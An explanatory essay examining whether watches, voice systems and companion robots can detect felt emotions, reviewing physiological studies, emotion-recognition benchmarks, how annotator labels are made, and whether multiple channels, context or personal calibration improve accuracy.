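The body responds to emotion, but on average the heart speeds up only slightly more in anger than in happiness. If changes in heart rate follow a bell curve with the same spread in both states, a randomly chosen angry person will have a larger rise than a randomly chosen happy person only about 55% of the time. Skin conductance rises slightly more in happiness than in anger. Breathing looks more promising, but the high figure for anger comes from only five samples, and their results differed widely.

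Huawei's watches label high stress as either "Excited" or "Anxious". Going by these averages, heart rate is a poor way to tell the two apart, since it rises almost equally in sadness and happiness.

A pattern across several measures might still identify an emotion when no single measure can. To test this, Siegel and colleagues trained a classifier to tell apart five emotions and a neutral state, and it was right 31.5% of the time. It did best on anger, but largely because it used that label so often, and its false alarms for anger were nearly as common as its correct answers. The 31.5% is a rough figure because most studies had recorded only a few signals. More than half of the values the classifier needed were missing, and the researchers estimated them with the kind of algorithm that film services use to predict ratings. The classifier also worked from the average results of whole studies,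 not from individual people's data. Averages hide much of the variation that a watch would have to deal with, though a watch would at least use the same sensor on the same wearer every time.

### The case for bodily fingerprints

Barrett was one of the two senior authors on the meta-analysis, which was designed to compare her theory with its rivals. Some researchers read the evidence differently. In 1992 the psychologist Robert Levenson argued in *Autonomic Nervous System Differences among Emotions* that there was enough evidence to assert "a limited set of autonomic differences among emotions". The supplement to the 2019 review cites two later reviews, by Friedman and by Kreibig, both from 2010, that also make a case for emotion-specific patterns. According to the supplement, however, all four meta-analyses on the question found no patterns that were both consistent and specific.

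According to Siegel and colleagues, Levenson mainly explains the weak results by arguing that the emotions produced in laboratories are too weak. Looking at a photograph of something frightening is not much like being frightened, and distinct bodily patterns for each emotion might appear in real life. Siegel and colleagues found that the method of inducing emotion explained little of the variation between studies. This is evidence against a few bad methods hiding the patterns, but Levenson could still be right if all the methods produce emotions that are too weak.

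Even if Levenson is right, bodily fingerprints that appear only in strong emotion would help companion makers only with rare episodes of rage or terror. The surveys of people's daily feelings found that most everyday anger is mild, so a watch would mostly have to detect emotions as weak as those in the laboratory.

Other researchers have reported classifiers that recognise emotions from the body or brain more often than chance. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* explains how such studies usually work. Researchers start with a list of emotions, choose films or music that evoke the most typical instances of each emotion and keep the categories as distinct as possible, and then train a classifier on people's responses. A positive result shows that responses to those selected materials differ, but the situations in a user's everyday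 life at home are not selected this way.

### A miscarriage, an explosion and a skin sensor

*The Machine Can Say It but Cannot Hear It* (Argasiński, 2026) tested whether bodily signals follow reported feelings when the emotions are fairly strong. Twenty volunteers in virtual reality sorted the victims of a bus crash by how urgently they needed help. The software interrupted them with six distressing events in random order: an aggressive bystander, an explosion, a panicking victim, people filming the scene on their phones, a pregnant victim having a miscarriage, and a scream. The volunteers rated their feelings at the start and after each event, while inexpensive sensors recorded their skin conductance and heartbeat. The study compared each person's responses only with their own baseline.

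Every event made people feel much worse, with falls in reported valence of 1.1 to 1.7 standard deviations. Skin conductance rose clearly for the explosion, and less strongly for the panicking victim and the aggressive bystander. The miscarriage caused the largest fall in valence and considerable sadness and guilt, but hardly changed skin conductance. Within individuals, the correlation between changes in valence and changes in skin conductance was 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. Argasiński concludes that the body was responding to how sudden an event was rather than to what it meant.

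That reading is plausible, but the study alone is weak evidence for it. With so few people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.3. All six events were unpleasant, and a mix that included pleasant ones might have given a different result. Engineers also mostly use skin conductance to estimate arousal, so a weak link with valence is not very surprising.

Oddly, the volunteers did not report feeling more aroused after any of the events, even the explosion. Argasiński acknowledges that their arousal might have risen briefly and faded before they gave their ratings. If so, the skin sensor may have detected a real change that the questionnaire missed, and asking people during the event would be a better test.

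The choice of baseline also made a large difference. Five of the six events seemed to raise skin conductance when compared with sitting at rest, but only three did when compared with a period of similar activity. A watch that uses a quiet moment as its baseline could therefore classify unloading the dishwasher as an emotional event.

### Which claims each channel supports

The evidence gives makers of voice products and watches different things to claim, at least when they use one channel at a time.

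| Channel | 1. Sounds or signals | 2. Perceived emotion | 3. Felt valence or arousal | 4. Felt emotion category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound of the voice | Yes, with a decent microphone | Yes, best for arousal | Weak for valence, almost nothing for arousal in natural speech | Not supported |
| Words | Yes, as a transcript | Yes, best for valence | Modest for valence, perhaps good when the subject matters to the speaker | Weak, judging by sadness |
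| Heart rate and skin conductance | Yes, if the sensor fits and works | Does not apply | Some response to sudden events, little information about valence | Not supported |

A voice company whose product fails at claims 3 and 4 can still make claim 2. It can tell developers that a user sounds agitated to most listeners, and the speech model's results on MuSE suggest that such a report could be reasonably accurate even when the user doesn't feel agitated. A watch company can't make claim 2, because people don't judge each other's emotions by skin conductance. If its evidence for claim 3 is weak, it can only report the signal itself, such as a pulse of 95.

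## What a classifier's accuracy score measures

Faces, voices and heartbeats are only weakly related to the feelings people report, yet UBTECH advertises an accuracy above 90% for its companion robot. The two don't necessarily conflict, because researchers compared these signals with what people said they felt, while developers usually measure accuracy against labels that somebody else gave to a recording. To interpret a score, a reader has to know who chose the labels and what they were judging.

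### Where the labels come from

Some labels come from instructions to actors. For RAVDESS, a well-known collection of speech and song, 24 professional actors performed set sentences in eight states, including calm, fearful and disgusted, according to *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026). A recording is labeled "fearful" because the actor was told to perform fear, whatever the actor felt. A classifier that does well on these recordings has learned how actors perform an emotion on request.

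Most large collections instead use observers' judgements, which by design record perceived emotion. Tsfasman, Ghorbani and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Emotion-Memory Link* that engineers prefer these judgements because annotators are easier to find than self-reports are to collect, several annotators can judge the same moment, and they rely on outward behaviour, as the finished model will. For the video meetings in that study, annotators were trained to concentrate on visible cues rather than inferred internal states.

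Self-reports are the least common source. In *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era*, Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues (2026) mention one collection, Hume-Reaction, in which the people on camera rated their own reactions. They treat it as a borderline case because they define facial expression recognition as reading what a face displays, and use "facial affect recognition" for inferring a hidden state such as felt emotion. By their definition, a high score in facial expression recognition supports claim 2, about perceived emotion.

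### Three benchmarks and their best scores

A benchmark is a shared set of labelled recordings that researchers use to compare their systems. The table describes one benchmark each for faces, speech and video with sound.

| | AffectNet (faces) | MSP-Podcast (speech) | MER-Cross (video, sound and words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the labels | Human annotators | Crowd workers and trained students, at least five per clip | Students, by majority vote |
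| Options | Neutral, happy, sad, angry, afraid, disgusted, surprised and, in some tests, contemptuous | The same eight, plus "other" | Neutral, angry, happy, sad, worried, surprised |
| Agreement between annotators | Same label about 60% of the time | Kappa of 0.41 overall and 0.51 on the test clips | No figure published |
| Leading score, 2025–2026 | 74.8% accuracy with seven labels, 72.6% with eight | 43.2% accuracy | 78.3% weighted F1 |

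AffectNet contains about a million photographs from the web, and human annotators labeled roughly 404,000 of them. Cardia Neto, Ferrari and Berretti (2026) attribute the 60% agreement figure to the benchmark's creators in *Revisiting Emotions Representation for Recognition in the Wild*. The leading scores come from *ExpressNet-MoE* (2025) and may slightly overstate the system's accuracy. Georgiou and colleagues list 68.4% as the best recent result for seven labels, and they warn that published scores used different data splits and training conditions.

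The models seem to do better than the annotators, even though the annotators supplied the answers. Suppose for each photograph, 75% of people would choose one label and 25% another. Two people picked at random would agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), while a model that always gave the more popular label would match a randomly chosen person 75% of the time. It would get this score by predicting the usual opinion about a face, without any information about what the person in the photograph felt.

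MSP-Podcast contains 409 hours of podcast speech in clips of about 3 to 11 seconds. *The MSP-Podcast Corpus* (Busso, Lotfian and colleagues, 2025) measures agreement between annotators with kappa, which is 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. The paper describes a kappa of 0.41 as high for natural speech with eight options. *MEDUSA* (2025), a combination of 14 models, has the highest accuracy and won that year's Interspeech challenge. According to *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (2025), the test used 400 clips of each of the eight emotions, so always giving the same answer would score 12.5%.

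Listeners probably still do this task better than MEDUSA, the winning system. If they used the eight labels about equally often, a kappa of 0.51 means that two listeners agreed on roughly 57% of the test clips. MEDUSA matched the listeners' most common answer on 43%. Even though claim 4 is hard, a voice company can't assume that claim 2 is easy.

MER-Cross is part of an annual competition described in *MER 2026* (Lian, Jia and colleagues, 2026). Each system receives a silent video of someone listening, along with audio of the person speaking to them, and must name the listener's emotion. A companion robot has a similar task when it monitors a user's reaction to what the robot says. The top score, a weighted F1 of 78.3%, comes from the final ranking in *From Expression to Reaction* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), whose system came second with 76.3%. For each emotion, F1 combines the share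 of the system's uses of that label that are correct with the share of that emotion's clips that the system finds. Weighted F1 averages these scores, giving more weight to emotions that appear in more clips.

None of these three scores involved asking the people in the recordings how they felt.

### How annotators come to agree

Martinez-Lucas, Salman and colleagues note in *Affective Priming in Emotional Annotations and its Effect on Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) that researchers in this field judge the reliability of labels by how much annotators agree. Barrett uses "reliability" differently, to mean how often a signal accompanies an emotion. Agreement depends heavily on how researchers collect the labels, and giving annotators a fixed list of emotion words can raise it considerably.

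Suppose ten listeners hear the user's curt "Fine" and describe it in their own words. Three say "irritated", two "annoyed", two "hurt", two "tired" and one "distracted". Only six of the 45 possible pairs of listeners use the same word, so agreement is 13%. Researchers then ask them to choose from seven options: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral. The irritated and annoyed listeners would probably choose anger, the hurt and tired ones sadness, and the last one neutral. Sixteen pairs now agree, or 36%. The recording enters the benchmark as "anger", although none of the ten used that word in their own descriptions.

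Part of this increase is harmless, because "irritated" and "annoyed" mean nearly the same thing. Treating them as one word raises agreement from 13% to 27%. The rest comes from combining "hurt" and "tired" under sadness, which matters more because a companion should respond differently to each. Kappa doesn't solve this problem, because it corrects for chance agreement, and listeners who all translate "hurt" into "sadness" aren't guessing.

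Busso and colleagues tried to reduce this effect by letting listeners choose "other" and type a word. The most common words were "confused", "excited" and "concerned". The researchers also asked listeners to tick every emotion they heard from a longer list of 16. Apart from their main answers, listeners most often ticked concern, amusement and frustration, none of which is on the main list.

Another part of the MER competition lets systems use any emotion words, but the organisers had annotators choose the correct answers from words that the best systems had produced a year earlier. The scoring then merges synonyms and groups specific emotions under a few broad ones, so a system can get credit for a related word with a different meaning.

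Researchers also select and train their annotators. For MER-Cross, candidates labelled 12 trial clips, and the organisers dropped those who differed markedly from the majority. Busso and colleagues removed 430 crowd workers and their 44,968 answers. They had good reason to be strict, since apparent bots had been labelling whole batches "happy". Their student annotators received weekly reports comparing them with colleagues. Students whose agreement fell too low had to relabel problem clips and then saw the others' answers. This probably removed a lot of careless work, but it also taught the students to hear emotions as their colleagues did. *Training speech emotion classifier without categorical annotations* (2022) reports a kappa of only 0.23 for an earlier release of their dataset.

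Finally, organisers drop recordings on which people disagree. In that earlier release of MSP-Podcast, 19.4% of clips had no agreed label, and the Interspeech challenge left such clips out of its test. In one MER task, annotators compared two descriptions of the emotion in each of 1,000 videos, and the organisers kept only the 380 videos on which there was a consensus. The best baseline model picked the preferred description 79% of the time on those videos, but a companion also has to deal with moments when its user is hard to read.

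### From the score to the feeling

The case against treating these scores as proof of emotion detection has three premises:

1. A system's accuracy on a benchmark is how often it agrees with the labels.
2. Most labels record an emotion that observers perceived or actors performed.
3. Perceived and performed emotions often differ from felt emotions.

If all three premises are true, a high score doesn't establish that a system detects what people feel. The first premise is a definition, and the sources of the labels support the second. The conclusion depends mostly on the third, which weakens a high score as evidence more when labels and feelings differ more often.

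Suppose a system matches the label in a share *a* of cases, and the label matches the feeling in a share *q*. The system's accuracy about feelings must then lie between these limits:

lowest = a + q − 1 (or 0, if that is negative)

highest = 1 − |a − q|

If a system agrees with 90% of the labels and 60% of the labels match what people felt, it could be right about the feeling anywhere from 50% to 70% of the time. It is right 50% of the time if it disagrees only with labels that match the feeling, and 70% if it disagrees only with labels that are wrong and names the true feeling each time. If 95% of the labels match what people felt, the range is 85% to 95%, and the benchmark score is a good guide to how often the system is right about the feeling. The argument therefore fails for any collection whose labels nearly always match the feelings.

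Nobody can calculate *q* for AffectNet because nobody asked the people in the photographs what they felt. Tcherkassof and Dupré (2020), in *The emotion–facial expression link*, used 232 videos of people doing tasks designed to arouse emotion, and compared the people's own reports of their emotions with the judgements of 1,383 observers and of Affdex, an automatic classifier. Self-reported emotions and facial displays were only weakly consistent, and both the observers and the classifier inferred what the people felt with low accuracy.

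Affdex is an old program, and a modern one would probably read the faces better. Developers can't dismiss the observers' low accuracy as easily, because a system that learned to copy those observers perfectly would have made the same mistakes. Tcherkassof and Dupré also conclude that emotions and expressions are more likely to be socially constructed than inborn. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because a basic emotion theorist could attribute the same results to people hiding their feelings.

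Tsfasman and colleagues' study of video meetings provides more indirect evidence. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people remember moments when they felt strong emotion better than neutral ones. The study compared annotators' ratings of 30 group conversations with the moments participants later remembered, and could not distinguish the relationship from chance. The annotators may have missed what the participants felt. But the result may also reflect that they rated the mood of whole groups, or that people remember parts of a conversation for other reasons, such as an interesting fact.

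### What authors and readers see in the same post

*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed recent comparison, though it used written posts rather than faces or voices. The study recruited 123 social media users in the United States, who submitted 729 of their own posts. They ticked every emotion they believed each post expressed, from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Six other people then labelled each post from the same list. Three shared the poster's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Five language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also labelled every post.

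Agreement with the authors was poor, with kappa ranging from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. The average F1 score across emotions was 0.32 for readers similar to the author, 0.28 for other readers and 0.40 for the language models.

The readers did well when a post named the emotion or contained a phrase like "thank you", but badly when the feeling depended on something they didn't know. One person introduced a pet dove called Toki, added a smiley, and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism, but the text contained few clues to any of them. Many writers chose "neutral" for posts that seemed emotional to readers. Observers made a similar mistake in the customer-service conversations of *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, where they sometimes perceived desire in messages whose writers had reported feeling neutral.

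The study can't provide a value of *q* for a companion robot, because readers of a post have no tone of voice and often no surrounding conversation to go on, and a list of 28 options makes exact matches difficult. The writers also labelled what their posts expressed, which may differ from what they felt. Someone might write an enthusiastic birthday message while bored. But if readers so often miss what a writer meant to express, they are unlikely to reliably recognise feelings the writer didn't mean to express.

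### Perceived emotion as a goal

Predicting perceived emotion is sometimes useful in itself. For example, an app could check a voice message before the user sends it and warn that most people would hear it as angry. The warning could be right even if the user feels calm, because it is about how listeners would hear the message. MSP-Podcast is the right sort of test for that app, and an accuracy of 43% suggests the app would often be wrong.

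Such a developer still has to say whose perception counts. In MSP-Podcast, 75 students at one Texas university supplied about 66% of the emotional annotations. Their judgements may be a poor guide to how a message sounds to an older woman in Italy. Li and colleagues found that readers who resembled a text's author came slightly closer to the author's own labels, which suggests that background matters somewhat.

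A companion could use perceived emotion too, for instance to respond as a considerate stranger would. But this reply supports only claim 2, and "You seem angry" is a version of claim 4. If a maker defends its score as a measure of perceived emotion, it can't also advertise that score as the product's accuracy at detecting what its owner feels.

### Whether models can average out the errors

A more technical reply is that individual annotators make mistakes, but a model trained on labels from thousands of annotators learns what their judgments have in common. This is partly true. Suppose five observers judge whether a user is angry, and each is right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. A model trained on many such judgments could be more accurate than any single observer.

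The calculation assumes that the observers' mistakes are independent. If the user scowls because of a headache, all five observers may well say "angry", and so would another five hundred. Averaging removes mistakes that differ between observers, such as a slip of the mouse or one annotator's gloomy outlook, but leaves the mistakes they share, which come from the face itself. El-Tawil and colleagues found that listeners agreed with one another more than with the speaker, as one would expect if listeners share many of their mistakes.

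Benchmark scores can't reveal these shared mistakes, because the labels used to score the model contain the same mistakes. A model that learns to label everyone with a headache as angry will score well if the annotators did the same. Of the 185 scores that Georgiou and colleagues compiled across several tasks, 184 come from models trained and tested on the same dataset.

Attempts to clean the labels can make this worse. Wang and colleagues realised that a speaker may sound angry while keeping a neutral face, so the label "angry" would mislead a model that learns from faces. They used four vision-language models to judge each speaker's face and kept only the clips where enough of the judgements matched the label. They then used the resulting classifier to label videos of listeners, kept its most confident labels and trained on those. Together these steps raised the score from 64.3% to 73.4%,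 so they were a sensible way to improve it. But they trained the system on people whose faces plainly showed the labelled emotion and excluded cases like that of a user who is furious but has a blank face.

Cardia Neto and colleagues question whether giving a face a single label makes sense, comparing it to calling a cyan object either green or blue. They converted AffectNet's labels into mixtures, so a face might be mostly sad and partly afraid, and checked the results by asking people to rate how strongly they perceived each emotion. A mixture describes an ambiguous face better than one word does, but it still describes only what observers perceive.

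Inoshita (2026) argues in *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?* that averaging has a limit even in principle. Recruiting more annotators removes some of the disagreement between them, but some remains however many are recruited, because the expression itself is ambiguous. Researchers can afford only a handful of annotators, which is too few to estimate the remaining disagreement well for a single recording. A system's high confidence in one label is therefore no evidence that the ambiguity has gone. This warning is useful, but it concerns only disagreement among observers. If every observer agreed that the user with the headache was angry, there would be no ambiguity to estimate and the label would still be wrong.

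A model may still identify emotions more accurately than its annotators. In the study by Li and colleagues, the language models matched the authors' own labels better than human readers did. The models found 50% of the emotions that authors had ticked, compared with 29% for the readers most like the author, and 38% of the answers from each group were correct. A system might do the same with faces and voices. But Li and colleagues could detect the models' advantage only because they had asked the authors. A test against the human readers' labels would have counted some of the models' correct answers as mistakes.

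### Training and testing on self-reports

The obvious remedy is to replace observers' labels with self-reports, as Koch and colleagues did with students' voices. The MER competition now includes a task that uses self-reports. For that task, thirty people watched 15 video clips and used a joystick to show, once a second, how pleasant and how activated they felt. A cap recorded their brain activity with electrodes and near-infrared light, and competitors had to predict the joystick's position.

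The best baseline missed by 0.22 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. If people had used the whole scale evenly, always guessing the middle would have missed by 0.25. Entrants will have improved on the baseline, but few people will wear a 64-electrode cap to talk to a robot. The task matters because its score measures how well a system predicts felt valence and arousal, the subject of claim 3, even though the result looks much worse than 78%.

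Self-reports are harder to collect in bulk. Researchers can ask five more listeners to judge a clip, but only the speaker can report how they felt. The speaker may not answer the same way twice, so a maker shouldn't expect even a perfect system to agree with users' own answers 95% of the time.

### How far to trust what people say they feel

Some errors in self-report aren't random. Someone may realise only after dinner that they were angry throughout it, or say "I'm fine" to end a conversation. Li and colleagues came across this problem when some writers' labels for their own posts looked wrong. They kept those labels because nobody else can verify whether a person's label matches what they felt. When readers found a post emotional but its writer labelled it "neutral", the readers may have imagined the emotion, or the writer may have overlooked it or preferred not to admit it.

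Self-reports also depend on how the question is worded. A fixed list of emotions affects them much as it affects observers' labels. A user who feels let down but can choose only between anger and sadness will choose one, and the researchers will record a feeling that the user wouldn't have named. Koch and colleagues' question to students about "energy" had a similar weakness.

Tsfasman and colleagues note that when people report their emotions later, memory biases may also change which emotions they attribute to the event. People can avoid this by using a joystick to report their feelings as they happen, but watching their own feelings every second might change them.

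Researchers would like to check self-reports against a more objective measure but, as Barrett and colleagues conceded in 2019, none yet exists for emotion categories. The alternatives all depend on human judgement. Observers' labels are themselves judgements, and choosing a situation that "makes people angry" relies on the researcher's idea of what makes people angry. Researchers learn what a bodily signal means by recording it while people say how they feel, so using that signal to check self-reports would be circular.

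The circularity also affects Barrett's side, because much of the evidence that facial expressions match feelings only weakly comes from comparisons with self-reports. A critic who uses self-reports to show that cameras fail can't then call them worthless when a company uses them to show that its camera works. But this does little to help the company. If self-reports can't establish what users feel, the company loses the most direct evidence for its claim 4, and observers' labels are no better as evidence than they were before.

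### Whether a robot can still be wrong

Even if every measure of emotion depends on human judgement, we can still say that the robot is wrong about a user's feeling, not just that the robot and the user disagree. Doctors have no pain meter and rely mainly on what patients tell them, but a device that reported "no pain" for a patient with a broken leg would be wrong. The injury, the patient's words and the patient's behaviour are all evidence against that reading, and they are unlikely to mislead in the same way at the same time.

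The same reasoning works for the user who scowls and says "Fine." Suppose the user answers the robot with "No, I've got a headache", takes a painkiller, says the same thing an hour later and chats happily once the headache has gone. Any one of these could mislead, but together they make it very likely that the robot was wrong. If the user instead shouts "I am not angry!" and slams the door, the user's words and behaviour conflict, and the robot may have been right. Other cases may have no definite answer, such as when the user feels a vague unpleasantness that could become anger or gloom, but that doesn't make every case unanswerable.

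Inoshita concludes instead that the person who has an emotion should have the final say over its meaning. Inoshita states explicitly that this rule about authority needs a moral premise as well as facts about measurement. The rule allows for users sometimes being mistaken. A companion could accept "No, I'm not" and delete "angry" from its records even when the slammed door suggests otherwise, just as a polite friend might drop the subject without being convinced.

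A user could be angry without knowing it, but a maker who claims this about a particular user would need evidence about that person, such as what had happened that day or what the user said the next morning. A high score on MER-Cross wouldn't help, because it only measures how well the system predicts what a group of students would say about somebody else's face.

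## Whether context, several channels and personal calibration help

An AI companion can analyse the user's voice and words as well as their face. It may also have access to their calendar or messages, and after a few months it has a long record of that one person. All of this can improve its estimate of what the user feels. How much it helps depends on whether it adds new information, and sometimes the useful information doesn't come from a sensor.

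### Adding a sharp voice to a scowl

Bayes' rule makes it easy to add a second signal. Suppose a user is angry in 5% of moments, so the odds of anger are 1 to 19. A scowl with a likelihood ratio of 4.6 raises the probability of anger to 20%. If the user's voice is also sharp, and a sharp voice is three times as common in anger as at other times, multiplying the two ratios gives 13.8. The odds become 13.8 to 19, and the probability rises to about 42%. A third signal with a ratio of 3, perhaps from a watch, would bring it to 69%.

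The multiplication is correct only if the signals are independent given the emotion. When someone is angry, a scowl must not make a sharp voice any more likely, and the same must be true when they aren't angry. The second condition can easily fail, because a headache or a bad night's sleep can make someone who isn't angry both scowl and speak sharply.

In 10,000 moments, the user scowls 115 times in anger and 475 times for other reasons. Assume that the voice is sharp in 30% of angry moments and 10% of the rest. If the signals are independent, about 35 of the angry scowls and 48 of the others come with a sharp voice, so the probability of anger given both signals is 42%. But suppose that whatever makes the user scowl without anger also tends to sharpen the voice, so that 30% of those scowls, or about 143, come with a sharp voice too. The probability of anger is then 20%, the same as for a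 scowl alone, because the voice adds no information. A developer who multiplied the ratios as if the signals were independent would still report 42%.

Dependence between the signals can also make the combination more informative. If the user's scowls without anger come mostly from small print and bright sunlight, the voice might be sharp in only 5% of them, and a scowl with a sharp voice would then mean a 59% chance of anger. A developer who has measured the signals only separately can't tell which case applies.

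A neural network trained on faces and voices together can learn such overlaps from examples. But if it learns from observers' labels, it will also learn the mistakes those observers share, and the second channel may only make it more confident in them.

### Comparing many channels with the words alone

Engineers measure what each channel contributes with an ablation study, in which they remove the channel and check how far the score falls. *Quality-Controlled Multimodal Emotion Recognition in Conversations with Identity-Based Transfer Learning* (2025) reports a full set of ablations on two benchmarks: IEMOCAP, which contains acted conversations, and MELD, which contains dialogue from the television comedy *Friends*.

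| Channels | Accuracy on MELD | Accuracy on IEMOCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 42.3% | 52.1% |
| Face and voice | 48.7% | 58.3% |
| Words | 58.1% | 66.2% |
| Words and face | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| Words and voice | 62.5% | 72.9% |
| Words, face and voice | 64.8% | 74.3% |

Using several channels scores seven or eight percentage points higher than using the words alone. But the words alone score higher than the face and voice together on both benchmarks, and adding the face to a system that already uses the words and voice gains only one or two points. The face's weak results may be partly due to the software, which the paper suggests may have picked video frames that missed the peak of the expression.

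Another system also did worse without words. *MVFA* (2026) reports 67.4% accuracy on MELD with words, face and voice, and 47.2% with only face and voice. The weighted F1 score without words was lower still, at 35.4%, which suggests that the system often just gave the most common label. For the related task of estimating the intensity of emotional mimicry, *Multimodal Emotion Regression with Multi-Objective Optimization and VAD-Aware Audio Modeling* (2026) reports correlations of 0.46 for words, 0.36 for sound and 0.09 for video.

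Words aren't always the most accurate channel. In *Multimodal Video Emotion Recognition with Reliable Reasoning Priors* (2025), the system identified emotions correctly 74.2% of the time from sound alone, 66.3% from video alone and 51.9% from words alone. The ranking evidently depends on the recordings and on how well the system processes each channel, so a maker can't assume that either pattern holds for its product.

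The labels in MELD and IEMOCAP also limit what we can conclude from these gains. Annotators could see the dialogue when they chose the labels, so a system that uses the dialogue has some of the same evidence they had. The gain of seven or eight points is in recognizing perceived emotion (claim 2).

Fewer studies compare emotion detection with what speakers say they feel, and those that do show less benefit from the extra channels. In Koch and colleagues' study of students' spoken diaries, adding the sound of the voice to the transcripts raised the correlation with reported contentment only from 0.36 to 0.37. El-Tawil and colleagues found that models using words predicted speakers' own ratings of pleasantness better than a model using sound, whether the topic was important or trivial.

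### Sensing a feeling or understanding what the user said

Suppose the user comes home and says, "My manager has cancelled my holiday and I could scream." A companion that concludes the user is angry has good grounds for claim 4, which is about the category of emotion the user feels, and the user would probably agree. But the user has more or less stated the emotion, and anyone who read the sentence in a letter would conclude the same thing, so it seems odd to call this emotion sensing.

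The case is less clear-cut when a user says only that the holiday is off. The user hasn't named a feeling, so the companion has to infer one from general knowledge about holidays and managers. That inference could be wrong, since the user may have been dreading the trip. Language models can evidently make some inferences of this kind, since the transcript models of Koch and colleagues did almost as well without explicit emotion words.

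"Understanding" is probably a better name than "sensing" for both cases. A user who only wants a considerate reply may not care about the name, but the difference matters when a maker asks the user to accept a camera in the living room. If the user's words account for nearly all of a system's success, that success doesn't justify the camera. The maker would need to show that adding the face improves on the estimate from words alone.

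The difference also matters when the user says very little. A language model can infer almost nothing from "Fine", and a camera or a watch is supposed to help in such cases. The makers' argument for this is reasonable, because people often talk least when they feel worst.

*PULSE* (Wang, Nepal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could predict when cancer survivors would report wanting to change how they felt. Fifty survivors had kept short diaries while their phones recorded movement, screen use and similar behaviour. The model could query these records with eight tools, compare the day with the person's usual pattern, and look up similar past cases. Its balanced accuracy was 0.65 without the diary entry from that moment and 0.74 with it, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

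The phone signals were somewhat useful without the diary text, and adding the text helped considerably. But all 4,112 test entries came from moments when people had answered the survey, and the researchers only withheld the diary text from the model. People who ignore a survey may feel different from people who complete it, so the 0.65 might not hold when people don't respond. None of the four versions of the system used the diary alone, so the experiment can't show how much the phone signals add to the text.

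### What the situation changes

Context changes both how likely anger was before the user scowled and how strong the scowl is as evidence of anger. The table uses invented but plausible numbers for four situations.

| Situation | Chance of anger before the scowl | Scowls when angry | Scowls when not angry | Chance of anger after the scowl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary moment | 5% | 23% | 5% | 20% |
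| Filling in a tax form | 5% | 30% | 30% | 5% |
| Reading alone that the holiday is off | 50% | 23% | 5% | 82% |
| Hearing it from the manager in person | 50% | 5% | 5% | 50% |

A scowl at a tax form is not evidence of anger, because calm people scowl at tax forms too. A user facing a manager may well be angry but keep a straight face, so the camera doesn't help there either.

The user who reads the message alone is the most encouraging case for a maker, but most of the rise in the estimated chance of anger still comes from information about the message. A companion given that information but no camera would put the chance of anger at 50%. If it also had a camera and detected no scowl, it should lower its estimate only to 45%, so a calm face would be a poor reason to rule out anger.

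A companion can learn about the holiday only if the user mentions it or grants access to messages or a calendar. Much of what engineers call context therefore reaches the system as words, so adding context partly repeats the first remedy.

Constructionists, who share Barrett's general approach, have long asked for more research on context. In 2019, Barrett and colleagues called for studies of how people move their faces in "the variety of contexts that make up everyday life". Hoemann, Wormwood and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Multimodal, Idiographic Ambulatory Sensing Will Transform our Understanding of Emotion*. On the constructionist view, instances of anger vary so much that provoking anger once in a laboratory captures very little of the variation. They recommend following each person through daily life and measuring body, feelings and surroundings together.

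Barrett co-wrote that paper with three others, and it is much more hopeful about sensors than her reputation would suggest. It lists earbuds, sensors in socks, eye trackers and swallowable capsules as promising, and argues that real-time interventions based on such data could "revolutionize the detection and management of stress". Barrett objects to reading one signal the same way everywhere, so her objection would not apply to a system that learned what a signal meant for a particular person in a particular situation.

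Context can also become an excuse for failed results. When a camera misreads an emotion, its maker can say it needed more context, just as a constructionist can say that researchers who found no stable link between a signal and a feeling didn't measure the right situation. Either explanation may be true, but it can be tested only if someone names the situations in advance and predicts how the signal will behave in each.

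### Learning one person's habits

Personal calibration means fitting a system to one user. If a user scowls at every screen, the system should learn to discount the scowls. *Comparing personalized and population-based models for predicting momentary negative affect* (Hammelrath, Rane and colleagues, 2026) describes two general ways to do this. A fully personal model learns only from the user's own data. It can pick up habits that nobody else has, but it is useless at first because it has no data (the cold-start problem). A hybrid model starts with data from many people and then adjusts for the user, for example by adding a personal starting level or by comparing each pulse reading with that user's normal pulse.

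Either way, the companion has to learn from the user's answers, and few of those will involve a rare emotion. If a companion asks five times a day how the user feels, and the user reports some anger about 6% of the time, as people did in the two-week survey of daily emotions, a month yields about nine angry answers. A user who scowls in 23% of angry moments over the long run would probably scowl in about two of those nine, but could easily scowl in none or four. A year would yield about 113 angry answers, with only seven or eight of them reporting strong anger.

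Researchers also have to check whether a calibrated system does better than guessing each person's own average. Suppose one user typically rates their bad feelings at 2 out of 7 and another at 5. A model that always answers 2 for the first and 5 for the second will look quite accurate, although it never detects a change in either of them.

Hammelrath and colleagues applied this standard to 242 outpatients with depression, anxiety and related disorders. Up to eight times a day for two weeks, the patients rated eight negative feelings, such as sadness, nervousness and irritability, from 1 to 7. A watch recorded heart rate and activity, and a phone recorded location. The researchers trained their models on the first 80% of each person's ratings and tested them on the rest.

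*Incremental Value of Smartphone Sensing for Monitoring Momentary Affect Intensity in Adults* (Zhu, Yang and Thompson, 2026) reports a similar test on 133 adults, using phones without a watch. The table shows the average difference between the estimates and people's ratings, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Study and group | Person's own average | Best calibrated model |
|---|---|---|
| Hammelrath and colleagues, negative feelings, known users | 0.600 | 0.596 |
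| Hammelrath and colleagues, negative feelings, 24 new users | 0.682 | 0.693 |
| Zhu and colleagues, negative feelings | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Zhu and colleagues, positive feelings | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Calibration made a large difference for known users in the study of outpatients, but nearly all of the improvement came from learning each person's usual level. Models that used only the sensors, time and weather, with no information about the person, had an error of about 0.93. Once the usual level was known, the watch and phone data reduced the error by less than 1%. For new users, the calibrated model did slightly worse than predicting each person's own average, even though it had the first 80% of their ratings to adapt to.

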